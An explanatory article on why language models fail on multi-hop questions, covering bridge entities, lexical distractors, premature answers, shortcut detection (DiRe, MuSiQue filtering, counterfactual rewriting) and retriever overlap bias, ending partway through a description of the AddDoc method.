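# How language models fail on multi-hop questions: lexical distractors, premature answers and other shortcuts

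## Multi-hop questions and the ways an answer can go wrong

A multi-hop question takes several linked steps to answer, each supplying a fact that the next one needs. For example, answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers use such questions to test whether a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) can combine information as well as find it. *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2017) also gives a practical reason for combining information: a drug interaction may not appear in any single publication but may follow from protein interactions described in several.

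Language models get many multi-hop questions wrong, and they reach some of the right answers in a way the question's author did not intend. The mistakes are of different kinds and need different fixes. Better search, for instance, does little for a model that already has the right passage but doesn't use it.

### The parts of a question

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, write the facts behind the *Imagine* question as triples: (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). Each triple is one hop. *Imagine* is the source entity, the only one the question names. John Lennon is the bridge entity, which the question describes but doesn't name. He connects the two facts because he ends the first triple and begins the second. Yoko Ono is the target entity, the answer to the full question. A question that asks for only one hop is a sub-question.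 The two sub-questions here are "Who performed *Imagine*?" and "Who is John Lennon's spouse?", and the second can't be worded this way until the first has been answered.

A model that answers "John Lennon" has stopped one hop short. The mistake is easy to miss because the question asks for a person and John Lennon is a correct intermediate step. The question-answering system in *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) explicitly checks for this mistake and rejects any bridge entity given as the final answer.

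To describe longer questions, *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) treats each question as a graph whose nodes are hops, with an arrow wherever one hop needs another's answer. The graph for "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" is a straight line of three hops, whose answers are Belfast, Northern Ireland and the pound sterling. Other graphs branch. For example, to find out when the restaurant chain behind the word "McDonaldization" first opened in the country that contains Horndean, one has to identify McDonald's and England separately, in either order, before looking up the date.

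Definitions of a hop vary. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, call the notion somewhat abstract and note that datasets define it differently. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) counts the texts a reader must move between rather than the inferences. By that count, the *Imagine* question would need only one hop if a single encyclopedia article mentioned both Lennon's song and his marriage. Counting facts is better for studying errors, because a model can also make mistakes when combining two sentences from the same article.

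### A question with passages

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) presents about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. One of the questions is how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a former junior ice hockey team in Maine, played their home games.

The question has two gold passages, which contain the evidence needed for the correct answer. The passage on the team names the arena, the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, which is the bridge entity. The passage on the Colisée gives its capacity as 4,000, with 3,677 seated. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) split the same question into two sub-questions: which arena the team played in, and how many people the Colisée can seat.

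The question contains the team's name but not the arena's, so the passage about the team is much easier to find than the one about the arena. The Colisée passage contains two numbers, so even a reader who finds the right sentence can pick the wrong number.

### Types of question and settings

Both examples are bridge questions, in which the hops form a chain. A comparison question asks how two named things relate, such as whether the rock bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. An intersection question describes one thing by several properties, such as which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates had the nickname "The Cobra". Yang and colleagues sorted 100 HotpotQA questions by hand and found 42 chains, 27 comparisons and 15 intersections. Six more required using a bridge entity to infer a property of something named in the question, and another six were not multi-hop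 because they needed only one of the two passages.

The common labels are coarser. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) reports that HotpotQA is 80% bridge questions and 20% comparison questions. This split counts intersection questions as bridge questions, although they have no bridge entity for a model to stop at. A HotpotQA score for "bridge questions" therefore mixes two different tasks.

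The setting matters as much as the type. Often the experimenter supplies a fixed set of passages and the model only has to read them. In a closed-book test, the model gets no passages and must answer from what it learned in training. Biran and colleagues use the *Imagine* question this way. In a third setting, the model acts as a search agent, which searches or reads documents over several turns and decides when to answer. In *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe each turn as a choice between searching, decomposing the question and answering.

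Finding the right passages is especially hard for bridge questions. Yang and colleagues tested a 2018 reading model first with supplied passages and then with passages retrieved from all of Wikipedia. Its F1 score (an accuracy measure, explained below) fell from 59.1 to 30.4 on bridge questions, but only from 55.1 to 50.7 on comparison questions, which usually contain the names of both entities.

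A model can find the bridge entity and still lose it when the next search query is formed. *DRAGIN* (2024), which presents a competing method, gives an example from FLARE, a search method that turns the sentence a model has just written into a query after removing the words to which the model gave low probability. The model had correctly written that the Maineiacs' arena was the Androscoggin Bank Colisée. FLARE deleted "Lewiston", "home", "Androscoggin" and "Bank", the search returned an irrelevant passage, and the final answer was wrong.

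### Three datasets

Most experiments with supplied passages use HotpotQA's "distractor setting" or something modelled on it. A distractor is a passage or fact in the model's input that the answer does not require and that may mislead. Each question comes with ten passages in shuffled order, two gold and eight distractors. Yang and colleagues deliberately chose distractors worded like the question. They used the question as a query and ranked passages with tf-idf, a formula that scores texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

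Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, kept the ten passages but generated the questions from templates and Wikidata, a public database of facts. Their dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, has plain comparisons and three other types of question. Compositional questions are ordinary chains, such as "Who founded the company that distributed the film *La La Land*?" Bridge-comparison questions need a chain on each side before the comparison, as in asking which of two films has the older director. Inference questions, the smallest group at 7,478, express both hops in a single term. Finding Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandfather, for example, means finding his mother and then her father, but *ConRAG* (2026) points out that such a question gives no hint of the bridge.

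MuSiQue questions require up to four hops and come with up to twenty passages. Trivedi and colleagues built them by combining existing single-hop questions, then filtered out those that could be answered by a shortcut.

| Dataset | Questions | Hops | Passages (gold) | Record of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 112,779 | 2 | 10 (2) | supporting sentences |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 192,606 | 2 or 4 | 10 (2 or 4) | supporting sentences, fact triples |
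| MuSiQue | 24,814 | 2 to 4 | 20 (one per hop) | sub-questions with their answers |

All three are still in use. Fang and colleagues report results on each of them, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (November 2026) scores models on MuSiQue's 2,417 development questions with the original passages. Their age is a drawback because public questions can end up in training data, a concern Bhuiya and colleagues raise about benchmarks in general.

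### Scoring an answer

The two most common measures are exact match (EM) and F1. EM is 1 if the model's answer matches the reference answer exactly, ignoring capitalisation, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It equals 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. Papers average EM and F1 over all questions.

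*Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy* (Shao et al., 2023) reproduces the Maineiacs question, whose reference answer is "3,677 seated". The answer "3,677" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is (2 × 1 × 0.5) / 1.5, or about 0.67, and its EM is 0. The answer "5,948 seated", with the capacity of some other arena, would have an F1 of 0.5 because it shares one of its two words with the reference.

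Exact match is often too strict. Shao and colleagues also had a language model judge the answers, and sampled 80 cases in which the judge and exact match disagreed. In 79 of them, exact match had rejected an answer that the judge accepted. The researchers checked the cases by hand and found that the judge was right in 78 of the 80.

### Where the answer goes wrong

The earliest failure is to take the answer from the wrong passage. Shao and colleagues gave the Maineiacs question to a system that retrieves passages, drafts an answer, and then retrieves again with the draft added to the query. The first retrieval returned a passage on the team and another on the Bangor Auditorium, a 5,948-seat arena elsewhere in Maine. The model correctly named the Colisée but gave the Auditorium's capacity. The second retrieval, with the Colisée's name now in the query, found the right passage, and the model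 corrected its answer to 3,677. The Bangor passage appears to be a lexical distractor, a passage that attracts a model through words it shares with the question or with the sentence holding the answer, in this case "arena" and "seat".

In that case the bridge entity was right. A model may instead follow a distractor chain, which is two or more linked distractors that form a complete but wrong path to an answer. For example, Bhuiya and colleagues wrote fake passages that place the Maineiacs in an invented "Maple Leaf Arena" with room for 4,500. The model then gets the bridge entity wrong at the first hop, and the second hop is consistent with that mistake, so checking the last step against its passage would not reveal the error.

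A model can overlook evidence even when nothing misleads it. With both gold passages in the input, it may reply that the capacity is unknown, or fail to connect the team's arena with the passage that describes it. Coverage, the share of required hops for which the model has evidence, is complete in this case, but the answer is still wrong. Shao and colleagues examined 20 HotpotQA failures of their system by hand and attributed only 2 to bad reasoning over complete evidence. Retrieval was at fault in 13, and the remaining 5 were correct answers that the scoring had rejected. Twenty cases from one system are too few for firm proportions, but they show that answers marked wrong can have very different causes.

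A model can also settle on an answer too early. It reads about the team, sees the name of the arena, and answers with that name or with a capacity it recalls imperfectly. This can be called "premature attribution", though the literature has no agreed name for it. The model treats an entity as a final or intermediate answer before resolving the hops that would justify it. "John Lennon" is a premature final answer. Concluding that the Maineiacs played at the Bangor Auditorium, without having read about the team, would be a premature intermediate one. Fang and colleagues use the terms "premature-answer risk" and "premature answer commitment", and subtract an "early-answer penalty" when their controller scores the option of answering. Other names are early commitment, under-search and missing hops.

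The last failure is a shortcut that leads to the right answer, so it can't be detected from the score. A shortcut is any way of reaching an answer, right or wrong, that skips a hop the question's author meant to require. For example, if only one of the ten passages gives a number of seats, a model can return that number without using any of the information about hockey. Shortcuts also occur in closed-book tests. To filter them out, Biran and colleagues remove the mention of the performer and check whether a model still completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". If it does, they discard the question for that model.

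### What one score leaves out

The final answer rarely shows which of these things happened. "5,948" could come from a distractor or from a model that answered before finding the Colisée's passage. In Shao and colleagues' example, both descriptions are fair.

Right answers can be just as ambiguous, as Trivedi and colleagues show with simple algebra. Suppose a model gets any one hop right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If it works through all *k* hops of a question, it succeeds with probability at most *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, which is about 66% for four-hop questions when *p* = 0.9. A second model could get the same score by ignoring the first three hops and guessing the last from surface clues, if its guesses were right 66% of the time.

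Yang and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and had models mark the sentences that supported each answer. Their 2018 model got the answer exactly right on 44.4% of the development questions, but it got both the answer and the supporting sentences exactly right on only 11.6%. Some of that gap comes from disagreement about which sentences count as support, since crowd workers scored only 52.3% on the combined measure.

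Bhuiya and colleagues asked Llama-2-13B, an open model from 2023, 1,000 HotpotQA questions and, separately, their sub-questions. They counted an answer as correct if its F1 was above 0.5. The model got 52.1% of the full questions right, including 10.7% for which it got at least one sub-question wrong. Those cases suggest that it took a shortcut or, occasionally, that the scoring unfairly marked a sub-question wrong. On another 25%, it answered both sub-questions correctly but failed the full question, which accounts for slightly more than half of its errors. The model is old and its percentages will not carry over to current ones, but a newer model's total score could hide equally large mismatches between its results on full questions and sub-questions.

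## Right answers reached without all the hops

"In which county is Mark Dismore's birthplace located?" is a two-hop question. The first hop goes from Dismore, an American racing driver, to his birthplace, Greenfield, Indiana, and the second goes from Greenfield to Hancock County. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) reports a case in which a language model was given a passage about Greenfield, the seat of Hancock County, and correctly answered "Hancock County". But when asked only where Dismore was born, the model replied "Unanswerable".

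That reply suggests that the model never completed the first hop. The answer had to be a county, the passage contains one, and the model probably just picked it. The same method would have produced Franklin County from a passage about Greenfield, Massachusetts. But a single example can't rule out that the model had learned Dismore's birthplace in training and treated the sub-question as a test of what the passage contained.

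### Reading one passage at a time

One way to find out how many questions have such shortcuts is to test a model that cannot combine passages, since it must reach any correct answer some other way. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) does this with a model built from BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers fine-tuned for many reading tasks. The model read each HotpotQA question with one of the question's ten passages at a time. For each passage, it proposed an answer and scored how likely the passage was to contain no answer. It then returned the answer from the passage with the lowest no-answer score.

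This model reached an F1 of 67.08 on HotpotQA's validation questions. The best published system that Min and colleagues listed for comparison scored 69.76 on the hidden test set.

One example question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a reserve in the Congo was set up to protect. A model is supposed to identify the bonobo from the reserve's passage, then find "pygmy chimpanzee" in the bonobo's passage. But only one of the ten passages is about an animal, so a model can find the answer there without using the reserve's passage. To test how well their model could do from the type of answer alone, the researchers cut every question down to five words, starting from the question word. The bonobo question becomes "What is the former name". F1 fell by only 15 points, to 52.13.

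People can also reach right answers without all the hops. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions with the passage containing the answer and the eight distractors, but without the other gold passage. The students scored 82.06 F1. A different group, who saw all ten passages, scored 87.37.

The researchers then sorted 100 bridge questions by what made them answerable:

- 27 really did need both gold passages.
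- 35 had weak distractors, as in the bonobo example, where nothing else in the input was of the right type.
- 26 contained redundant information. One describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures as an industrialist known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder, so the description adds nothing.
- 8 were ordinary single-hop questions.
- The other 4 had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

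It seems wrong to blame a model for skipping a hop it doesn't need. One passage settles who founded Kaiser Ventures, and a careful human reader would stop there too. The bonobo answer is also a shortcut, but it makes the model unreliable because it is a guess that could go wrong if the input mentioned a second animal.

Comparison questions allowed fewer shortcuts. On those that seemed to require facts about both entities, the single-passage model's F1 was 54.46, which is close to chance because most of these questions have only two possible answers.

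In tests by Min and colleagues, stronger distractors did little to make questions require multiple hops. For each question, they took the 50 Wikipedia passages that best matched its wording and kept the eight that their own model rated most likely to contain the answer. The model's F1 dropped from 67.08 to 46.84, but recovered to 60.10 after they retrained it on distractors chosen the same way. When they considered only passages about the right type of entity, F1 was even lower before retraining, at 40.73, but rose to 58.42 afterward. Much of the initial drop therefore came from the distractors being unfamiliar.

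Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested models that score single sentences instead of passages, each independently of the others. The models only have to pick a sentence that contains the answer. The simpler one turns the question into a vector *q* and each sentence into a vector *s*, and scores the sentence as *s*<sup>T</sup>*Wq*, where *W* is a matrix learned in training. It picked a correct sentence for 45.4% of HotpotQA questions, and a stronger version that matches individual words did so for 57.2%, compared with 5.4% for random choice.

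In one of their examples, the question is which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office in. The intended bridge is the Oberoi Group, but the sentence with the answer describes "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", so a model can find the answer without learning anything about the family. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that the 57.2% overstates how often a single sentence is enough, because a sentence may contain several plausible answers and choosing among them may take information from elsewhere.

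### Using passages without linking them

These restricted models show whether a dataset's questions can be answered without linking passages, but an ordinary model, which sees all the passages at once, might still link them. To test ordinary models, *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) defined "disconnected reasoning", or DiRe, in which a model uses several gold passages but none of them affects how it finds or uses the others.

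One example is a question about which country became independent when the Cold War began. A model that links the facts finds the year, 1947, and then looks for a country that became independent that year. A model that doesn't link them looks for any passage about a country gaining independence, finds India, and answers correctly. It may also find the Cold War passage separately, which makes its evidence look complete.

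The test for this removes passages from the input. Let *C* be the whole input and *F* the gold facts within it. The experimenter splits *F* into two non-empty parts, *F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub>, and runs the model once on *C* without *F*<sub>2</sub> and once on *C* without *F*<sub>1</sub>. Neither input contains enough to answer the question. The experimenter keeps the answer the model gave with more confidence. If that answer is correct, the model meets the DiRe condition, meaning it could have produced the right answer without connecting *F*<sub>1</sub> to *F*<sub>2</sub>.

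One multi-hop question asks how many people the Lewiston Maineiacs' arena can seat. One run leaves out the passage on the team, the only one that identifies the arena. If the model still confidently answers "3,677 seated", it can't have got the number by following the chain in the passages. A high score on inputs like these is therefore a bad result, because each correct answer is evidence of a shortcut.

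Two facts can be split into two groups in only one way, but *k* facts can be split in 2<sup>*k*−1</sup> − 1 ways, or seven for four facts. Success on any one split counts as disconnected reasoning, because reasoning is disconnected if it skips even one link.

Trivedi and colleagues estimate how much of a model's ordinary score depends on linking facts. For each question, they take the lower of the model's ordinary score and its DiRe score, then subtract the average of these from the model's average ordinary score. They applied this to XLNet, a 2019 language model that could read all ten HotpotQA passages at once. XLNet's answer F1 was 71.9, but only 17.5 points remained after the subtraction. HotpotQA's original 2018 baseline, a much simpler model, had about as many points left. On a combined measure of answers and supporting passages, XLNet beat the baseline by 14 points, but only 3 of those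 points came from linking facts, so most of the gain was not progress in multi-hop reasoning.

To check the method, the researchers also tested an XLNet model that could read only one passage at a time. Its ordinary and DiRe scores were nearly identical, as expected for a model that can't link information across passages.

Asking models to point to their evidence doesn't solve the problem, because a model can find each supporting passage without the other. Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the inputs with missing facts and pooled the passages it selected in the two runs. The pooled selections identified the supporting passages with an F1 of 91.2.

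There are two reasons for caution about DiRe scores. First, they measure what a model can do when part of the evidence is missing, and the same model might work differently when it has everything. Second, Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the test unfairly penalises a model that already knows the missing fact from training and connects it correctly to the rest. This was perhaps a minor worry for the models of 2020, but it is a serious one for a large language model, which may well have learned where the Maineiacs played.

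### The test on Llama-2

Bhuiya and colleagues ran a DiRe test on Llama-2-13B, which had not been fine-tuned on HotpotQA. The model's F1 was 68.7 on a set of original questions and 44.2 on the DiRe set, in which the bridging passage was missing. An F1 of 44.2 is surprisingly high for questions that the passages no longer answer. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that language models readily exploit shortcuts even without training on the dataset.

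This result is decent evidence that shortcuts exist for Llama-2, but a poor basis for estimating their size. The ratio of the two scores is 64%, but it can't be read as the share of the model's performance that survives without the bridge. The original set has 4,174 examples and the DiRe set has 5,000, so they can't match one to one, and Bhuiya and colleagues don't report the question-by-question minimum that the 2020 method uses. The original set also looks unusually easy, because the same model scored only 50.8 in their main HotpotQA baseline with the same kind of prompt. Without a closed-book run on the same questions, nobody can tell how much of the 44.2 came from reading a single passage and how much from memory.

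### How MuSiQue closes off shortcuts

Removing passages can also make it harder for models to score well on a dataset by using shortcuts. In the DiRe paper, Trivedi and colleagues turned each HotpotQA question into a group of three inputs, one with sufficient evidence and two with a gold passage missing. A model got credit for its answer only if it correctly classified the evidence in all three inputs as sufficient or insufficient. The score that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning fell from 59.8 to 40.7.

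That still left the original questions, many of which never needed two hops. For MuSiQue, which came out a year later, the same group wrote new ones from the bottom up:

1. They collected single-hop questions from five existing datasets based on Wikipedia.
2. They looked for pairs in which the answer to one question is a named entity mentioned in the other. "Where did Billy Giles die?" has the answer Belfast, so it can lead into a question about Belfast.
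3. They discarded pairs in which a model could answer the later question without the earlier answer. Suppose the later question is what currency a certain place uses. If a model gets it right with the place's name hidden, perhaps because the passages mention only one currency, the first hop is unnecessary.
4. They joined the surviving pairs into questions of two to four hops. *ConRAG* counts six different shapes among the resulting graphs.
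5. They divided the questions between training and test sets so as to keep the building blocks of test questions out of training.
6. They had people rewrite each set of linked sub-questions as one natural question.
7. They filled the input up to 20 passages with distractors, which they took from passages that contain the answers to other single-hop questions in the collection.

The source of the distractors can give away which passages are gold. A model given the 20 passages but not the question picked out the gold ones with an F1 of 66.4 when the distractors came from Wikipedia at large, and 0 when they came from the collection itself. Evidently the gold passages differed from ordinary Wikipedia text in ways the model could detect.

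Trivedi and colleagues compared MuSiQue with the two older datasets by testing fine-tuned models that lacked something they should have needed. They cut the older training sets to 20,000 questions to make the comparison fair. The scores are answer F1:

| What the model could use | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| The passages without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
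| The question without the passages | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Passages it could not link (DiRe) | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Everything (best model) | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
| Everything (people) | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

A model that wasn't given the question still scored 50.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which is the strangest result in the table. Presumably the passages alone reveal much of what one of the dataset's templates will ask.

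MuSiQue is clearly more resistant to shortcuts, and much of that is due to the filtering. Without step 3, the one-passage model would have scored 59.2 instead of 32.0. With an ordinary random split instead of step 5, it would have scored 85.1, and even the model without the question would have scored 69.5. A random split puts many of the same sub-questions and passages in both sets, so a model can do well by remembering which passages tended to contain answers.

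Still, 32.0 is almost two-thirds of the best model's 49.8. The scores by number of hops are another sign that some shortcuts remained. A model that worked through explicit sub-questions scored 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop, as one would expect if each extra hop is another chance to fail. A model that read all the passages and answered in a single step scored about 42 regardless of the number of hops, which suggests that it skipped some of them.

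MuSiQue's strongest protection against shortcuts is its unanswerable questions. For each question, Trivedi and colleagues made a second version with the same wording but without the evidence for one hop. A model gets credit for its answer only if it also recognises which version can be answered. A model that simply picks the only currency in the input will find one in both versions and fail the pair. Under this rule, the one-passage model's test score fell from 35.7 to 2.3, while the best full model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

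Many papers leave out the unanswerable twins. Yun and colleagues tested ten models on only the answerable questions in MuSiQue, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* also uses only those. Leaving out the twins gives a single accuracy figure that is simpler to report and compare, but it removes the check that worked best against shortcuts. The separation of training and test questions has held up better. *Compositional Self-Improvement* searched the 19,938 answerable training questions for overlap with the development set and had to exclude only 22 that matched a development question or sub-question.

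### Answering from memory

None of these filters does much to prevent a model from answering from memory. Yun and colleagues give the example "Who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*?" A language model correctly answered "Mike Medavoy" without being given any passages. It may have recalled both hops, from *UHF* to Orion Pictures and from Orion to Medavoy, or it may have associated the film directly with Medavoy. Either way, the answer doesn't show whether the model can find and combine evidence in passages.

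The simplest check is to ask the same question without the passages, which researchers call a closed-book or no-context probe. A correct answer must then come from memory or a guess. The no-passage row in the table above comes from such a probe, but it used BART-large, a small language model by current standards. Its 4.6 F1 on MuSiQue therefore doesn't show how much a model trained on far more text would remember. MuSiQue's filters have the same limitation, because they used models of that generation to decide which hops could be skipped.

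A model can also do well without the passages if the question format makes the answer easy to guess. On WikiHop, the multiple-choice dataset from Welbl and colleagues' 2017 paper, Chen and Durrett trained a model that saw only the question and the candidate answers. It chose correctly 59.7% of the time, while the best passage-reading system they compared it with scored 64.8%. In one question about a person's employer, only one candidate was an organisation that could be an employer. HotpotQA became just as vulnerable when they converted it to multiple choice with nine random entities as wrong options, with accuracy of 68.0% without the passages and 70.0% with them.

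A model can also skip hops in closed-book tests and still give the right answer from memory. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Opening the Black Box* that accuracy drops by nearly a factor of three when they exclude questions that a model can answer by linking the subject directly to the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model reads a passage by changing the facts in it, so that remembered facts no longer help. *Cofca* (2024), a benchmark by Wu, Yang and colleagues that appeared at ICLR 2025, uses a language model to rewrite source documents with invented facts. A language model then receives a rewritten passage and a worked example, and writes a new question of the same form as the example, along with its sub-questions and all the answers. The sub-questions let researchers check each step as well as the final answer. The test prompt includes an instruction to answer from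 the passage, so a model that recalls the real-world fact instead will give the wrong answer.

If researchers write new questions, a lower score could simply mean that the new ones are harder. Yun and colleagues avoid this in CRiT-QA by keeping MuSiQue's questions and replacing the facts along the chain with fictional ones. They also add false chains, but they report the results without them separately, which makes theirs one of the few direct measurements on models from 2025.

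Gemini-2.5-Pro got 59.08% of the questions exactly right with the real passages and 50.86% with the rewritten ones, a relative loss of 14%. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, went from 34.96% to 24.77%, a relative loss of 29%.

These losses only roughly measure how much memory had inflated the original scores. Some of the loss presumably comes from questions that the models had been answering from memory. Some must come from interference, where a model answers with the real fact despite having the invented one in the passage. Interference would lower the score even of a model that had used every passage properly the first time. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes, or stylistic clues that made the gold passages easier to use. The baseline is unclear too. Yun and colleagues describe it as a test on the gold passages alone, yet the figures are identical to the two models' scores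 on the standard MuSiQue set. If the baseline included MuSiQue's distractors and the rewritten version did not, the loss from changing the facts is larger than 8 to 10 points.

Yun and colleagues ran a no-context probe on the invented answers, which no model could have memorised, and both models scored exactly 0. This confirms that the models can't recall the fictional facts, but the same probe on the original questions would help more. It would show directly how much of Gemini's 59% the model could have answered without reading anything.

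## Passages that share the question's words

The question about the Lewiston Maineiacs' arena has eight content words: arena, Lewiston, Maineiacs, played, home, games, seat and people. The table below counts how many of them appear in each of three sentences. Two come from the gold passages, as Bhuiya and colleagues abridge them. The third is a constructed distractor about an invented team: "The arena where the Fairhaven Gulls played their home games can seat 5,200 people."

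| Sentence | Words it shares with the question | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage on the team | Lewiston, Maineiacs, played, home, games | 5 |
| Gold passage on the arena | arena, Lewiston, seat (as "seated") | 3 |
| Constructed distractor | arena, played, home, games, seat, people | 6 |

The sentence with the answer has the fewest matches, three, because the question doesn't include the words that would identify its passage, "Androscoggin Bank Colisée". One of the three, "Lewiston", matches only because the team played in the town it was named after.

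A raw count is cruder than a search formula such as tf-idf, which gives rare words more weight. "Maineiacs" is very rare, so tf-idf would probably still rank the team's passage first, but the word's rarity wouldn't raise the rank of the arena's passage, which lacks it.

A lexical distractor like the Fairhaven sentence can cause a wrong answer at two points. The retriever, which ranks passages and gives the model the highest-ranked ones, may rank the distractor above the gold passage and leave the gold passage out. Or the model may receive both passages and take its answer from the distractor.

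### Overlap in the retriever

Keyword search can only match words that occur in both the question and the passage. It usually scores passages with BM25, a relative of tf-idf that also adjusts for passage length. Embedding search is meant to be more flexible. A neural network turns the question and each passage into vectors, and the retriever ranks passages by how similar their vectors are to the question's, so "spouse" can match "wife".

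Even with that flexibility, a language model can misrank passages when the question doesn't name the entity that links it to the answer. Bacellar (2026), in *BRIDGERAG*, gives the example "Who is the spouse of the actor who played the Terminator?" The passage for the last hop describes Maria Shriver as the wife of Arnold Schwarzenegger and shares no content words with the question. A passage about the 1984 film contains "Terminator". In the example, a language model that scores each passage against the question alone ranks the film passage first. It ranks the Shriver passage first once its prompt also includes the passage on Schwarzenegger.

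Embedding retrievers also tend to score a document higher when it writes a name the way the question does. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested this on 250 questions, each with two documents that contained the answer. The documents differed only in that one used the question's form of a person's name, such as "Seyhun" instead of "Houshang Seyhoun". The retrievers consistently scored the exact match higher. For Dragon+, one of the stronger retrievers in the study, the average difference in score was 16.6 times its standard error.

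In a harsher test, eight retrievers scored pairs of documents, only one of which contained the answer. The document without the answer began with the name from the question written twice, then used the name again in a sentence that didn't answer the question. The other had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Dragon+ scored the document with the answer higher in 1.2% of cases, and ReasonIR-8B, the best of the eight, did so in 8.0%.

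Those figures reflect more than word overlap. The foil was also short and had the name at the start, and Fayyaz and colleagues found separately that retrievers favour short documents and early mentions. Repetition of the name had a weaker effect than either. GPT-4o, the reading model, answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when it had the document with the answer, but did about as well with the foil as with no document. When the researchers added a false answer to the foil, GPT-4o did worse than with no document.

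All of these questions were single-hop, so the document with the answer also mentioned the entity in the question. A preference for passages with matching names should be more harmful in multi-hop questions, because the last passage in the chain often doesn't mention that entity.

One way to see how much the original question limits a search is to let the system search again after each hop. Nguyen Phu, Nguyen Quang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperProve*, compared several systems with the same embedding retriever, BGE-M3, and the same reading model, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from 2025. The figures are the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct:

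| How the system searches | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, with the original question | 51.5 | 68.1 | 72.2 |
| Alternating searches with written reasoning (IRCoT) | 56.7 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
| One sub-question at a time, with earlier answers filled in (HyperProve) | 71.6 | 91.3 | 91.4 |

The gains are large, though not all of them come from better search terms. The systems in the lower rows call the language model more often, and HyperProve also follows stored links between facts.

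In a narrower experiment, Bacellar had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024, rank the same pool of up to 20 passages twice for each question, first using the question alone and then using both the question and the bridge passage. On 2WikiMultiHopQA's bridge-comparison questions, the share of gold passages ranked in the top five rose by 2.55 percentage points, to 87.6%. The change was about zero on the dataset's other three question types, and a half-point gain on MuSiQue was not statistically significant.

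This is much less than the Terminator example suggests. That question is an ordinary chain, and Bacellar measured no gain on those. One explanation is that the pool came from searches that had already used the bridge passage, so most of the benefit came before the ranking. On ordinary chains, 97% of the gold passages were in the top five either way. The experiment therefore shows that a capable model rarely needs the bridge passage to rank a good pool, but not that a retriever can build such a pool from the question alone.

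Keyword search sometimes works better than embedding search. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark of retrieval for agents that research a question over many searches, found that the keyword method BM25 consistently beat embedding retrievers. Results on another benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, show the opposite. *SAGE* attributes the disagreement partly to its longer documents, which average 13,376 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 6,733 in BrowseComp-Plus. For 86.5% of BrowseComp-Plus questions, the answer also appears in the first 512 tokens of at least one gold document, which favours retrievers that encode only the beginning. Exact matching helps once an agent knows the bridge entity and can search for it by name, because few passages contain a name like "Androscoggin Bank Colisée".

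### AddDoc and the readers of 2019

Overlap can also mislead the model that reads the passages. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, studied this with HotpotQA questions. One question asks for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked as a software engineer. The bridge is Tata Consultancy Services and the answer is Mumbai, but no distractor mentions a headquarters, so a model can find "Mumbai" by looking for the word "headquarters". In a sample of 50 bridge questions, 26 had a shortcut of this kind.

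AddDoc is their method for making the shortcut fail. It creates new passages as follows:

1. Copy the gold passage that contains the answer, here the one on Tata Consultancy Services.
2. Replace the answer with a similar word. Candidates come from the ten nearest neighbours in GloVe, a collection of word vectors, and "Mumbai" becomes "Delhi". In longer answers only one word changes, so "World's Best Goalkeeper" becomes "World's Best Defender".
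3. Replace the passage's title, which is usually the bridge entity, with a random title from the dataset. Tata Consultancy Services becomes "Valencia Street Circuit". If the copy mentions the title of the other gold passage, replace that as well. Without this step, the copy would state that Warrier's employer was in Delhi, and the question would have two answers.
4. Add the genuine passage that has the borrowed title, so that a model can't learn to recognise fakes by titles that occur only once.
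5. Put the new passages in place of ordinary distractors, which keeps the total the same.

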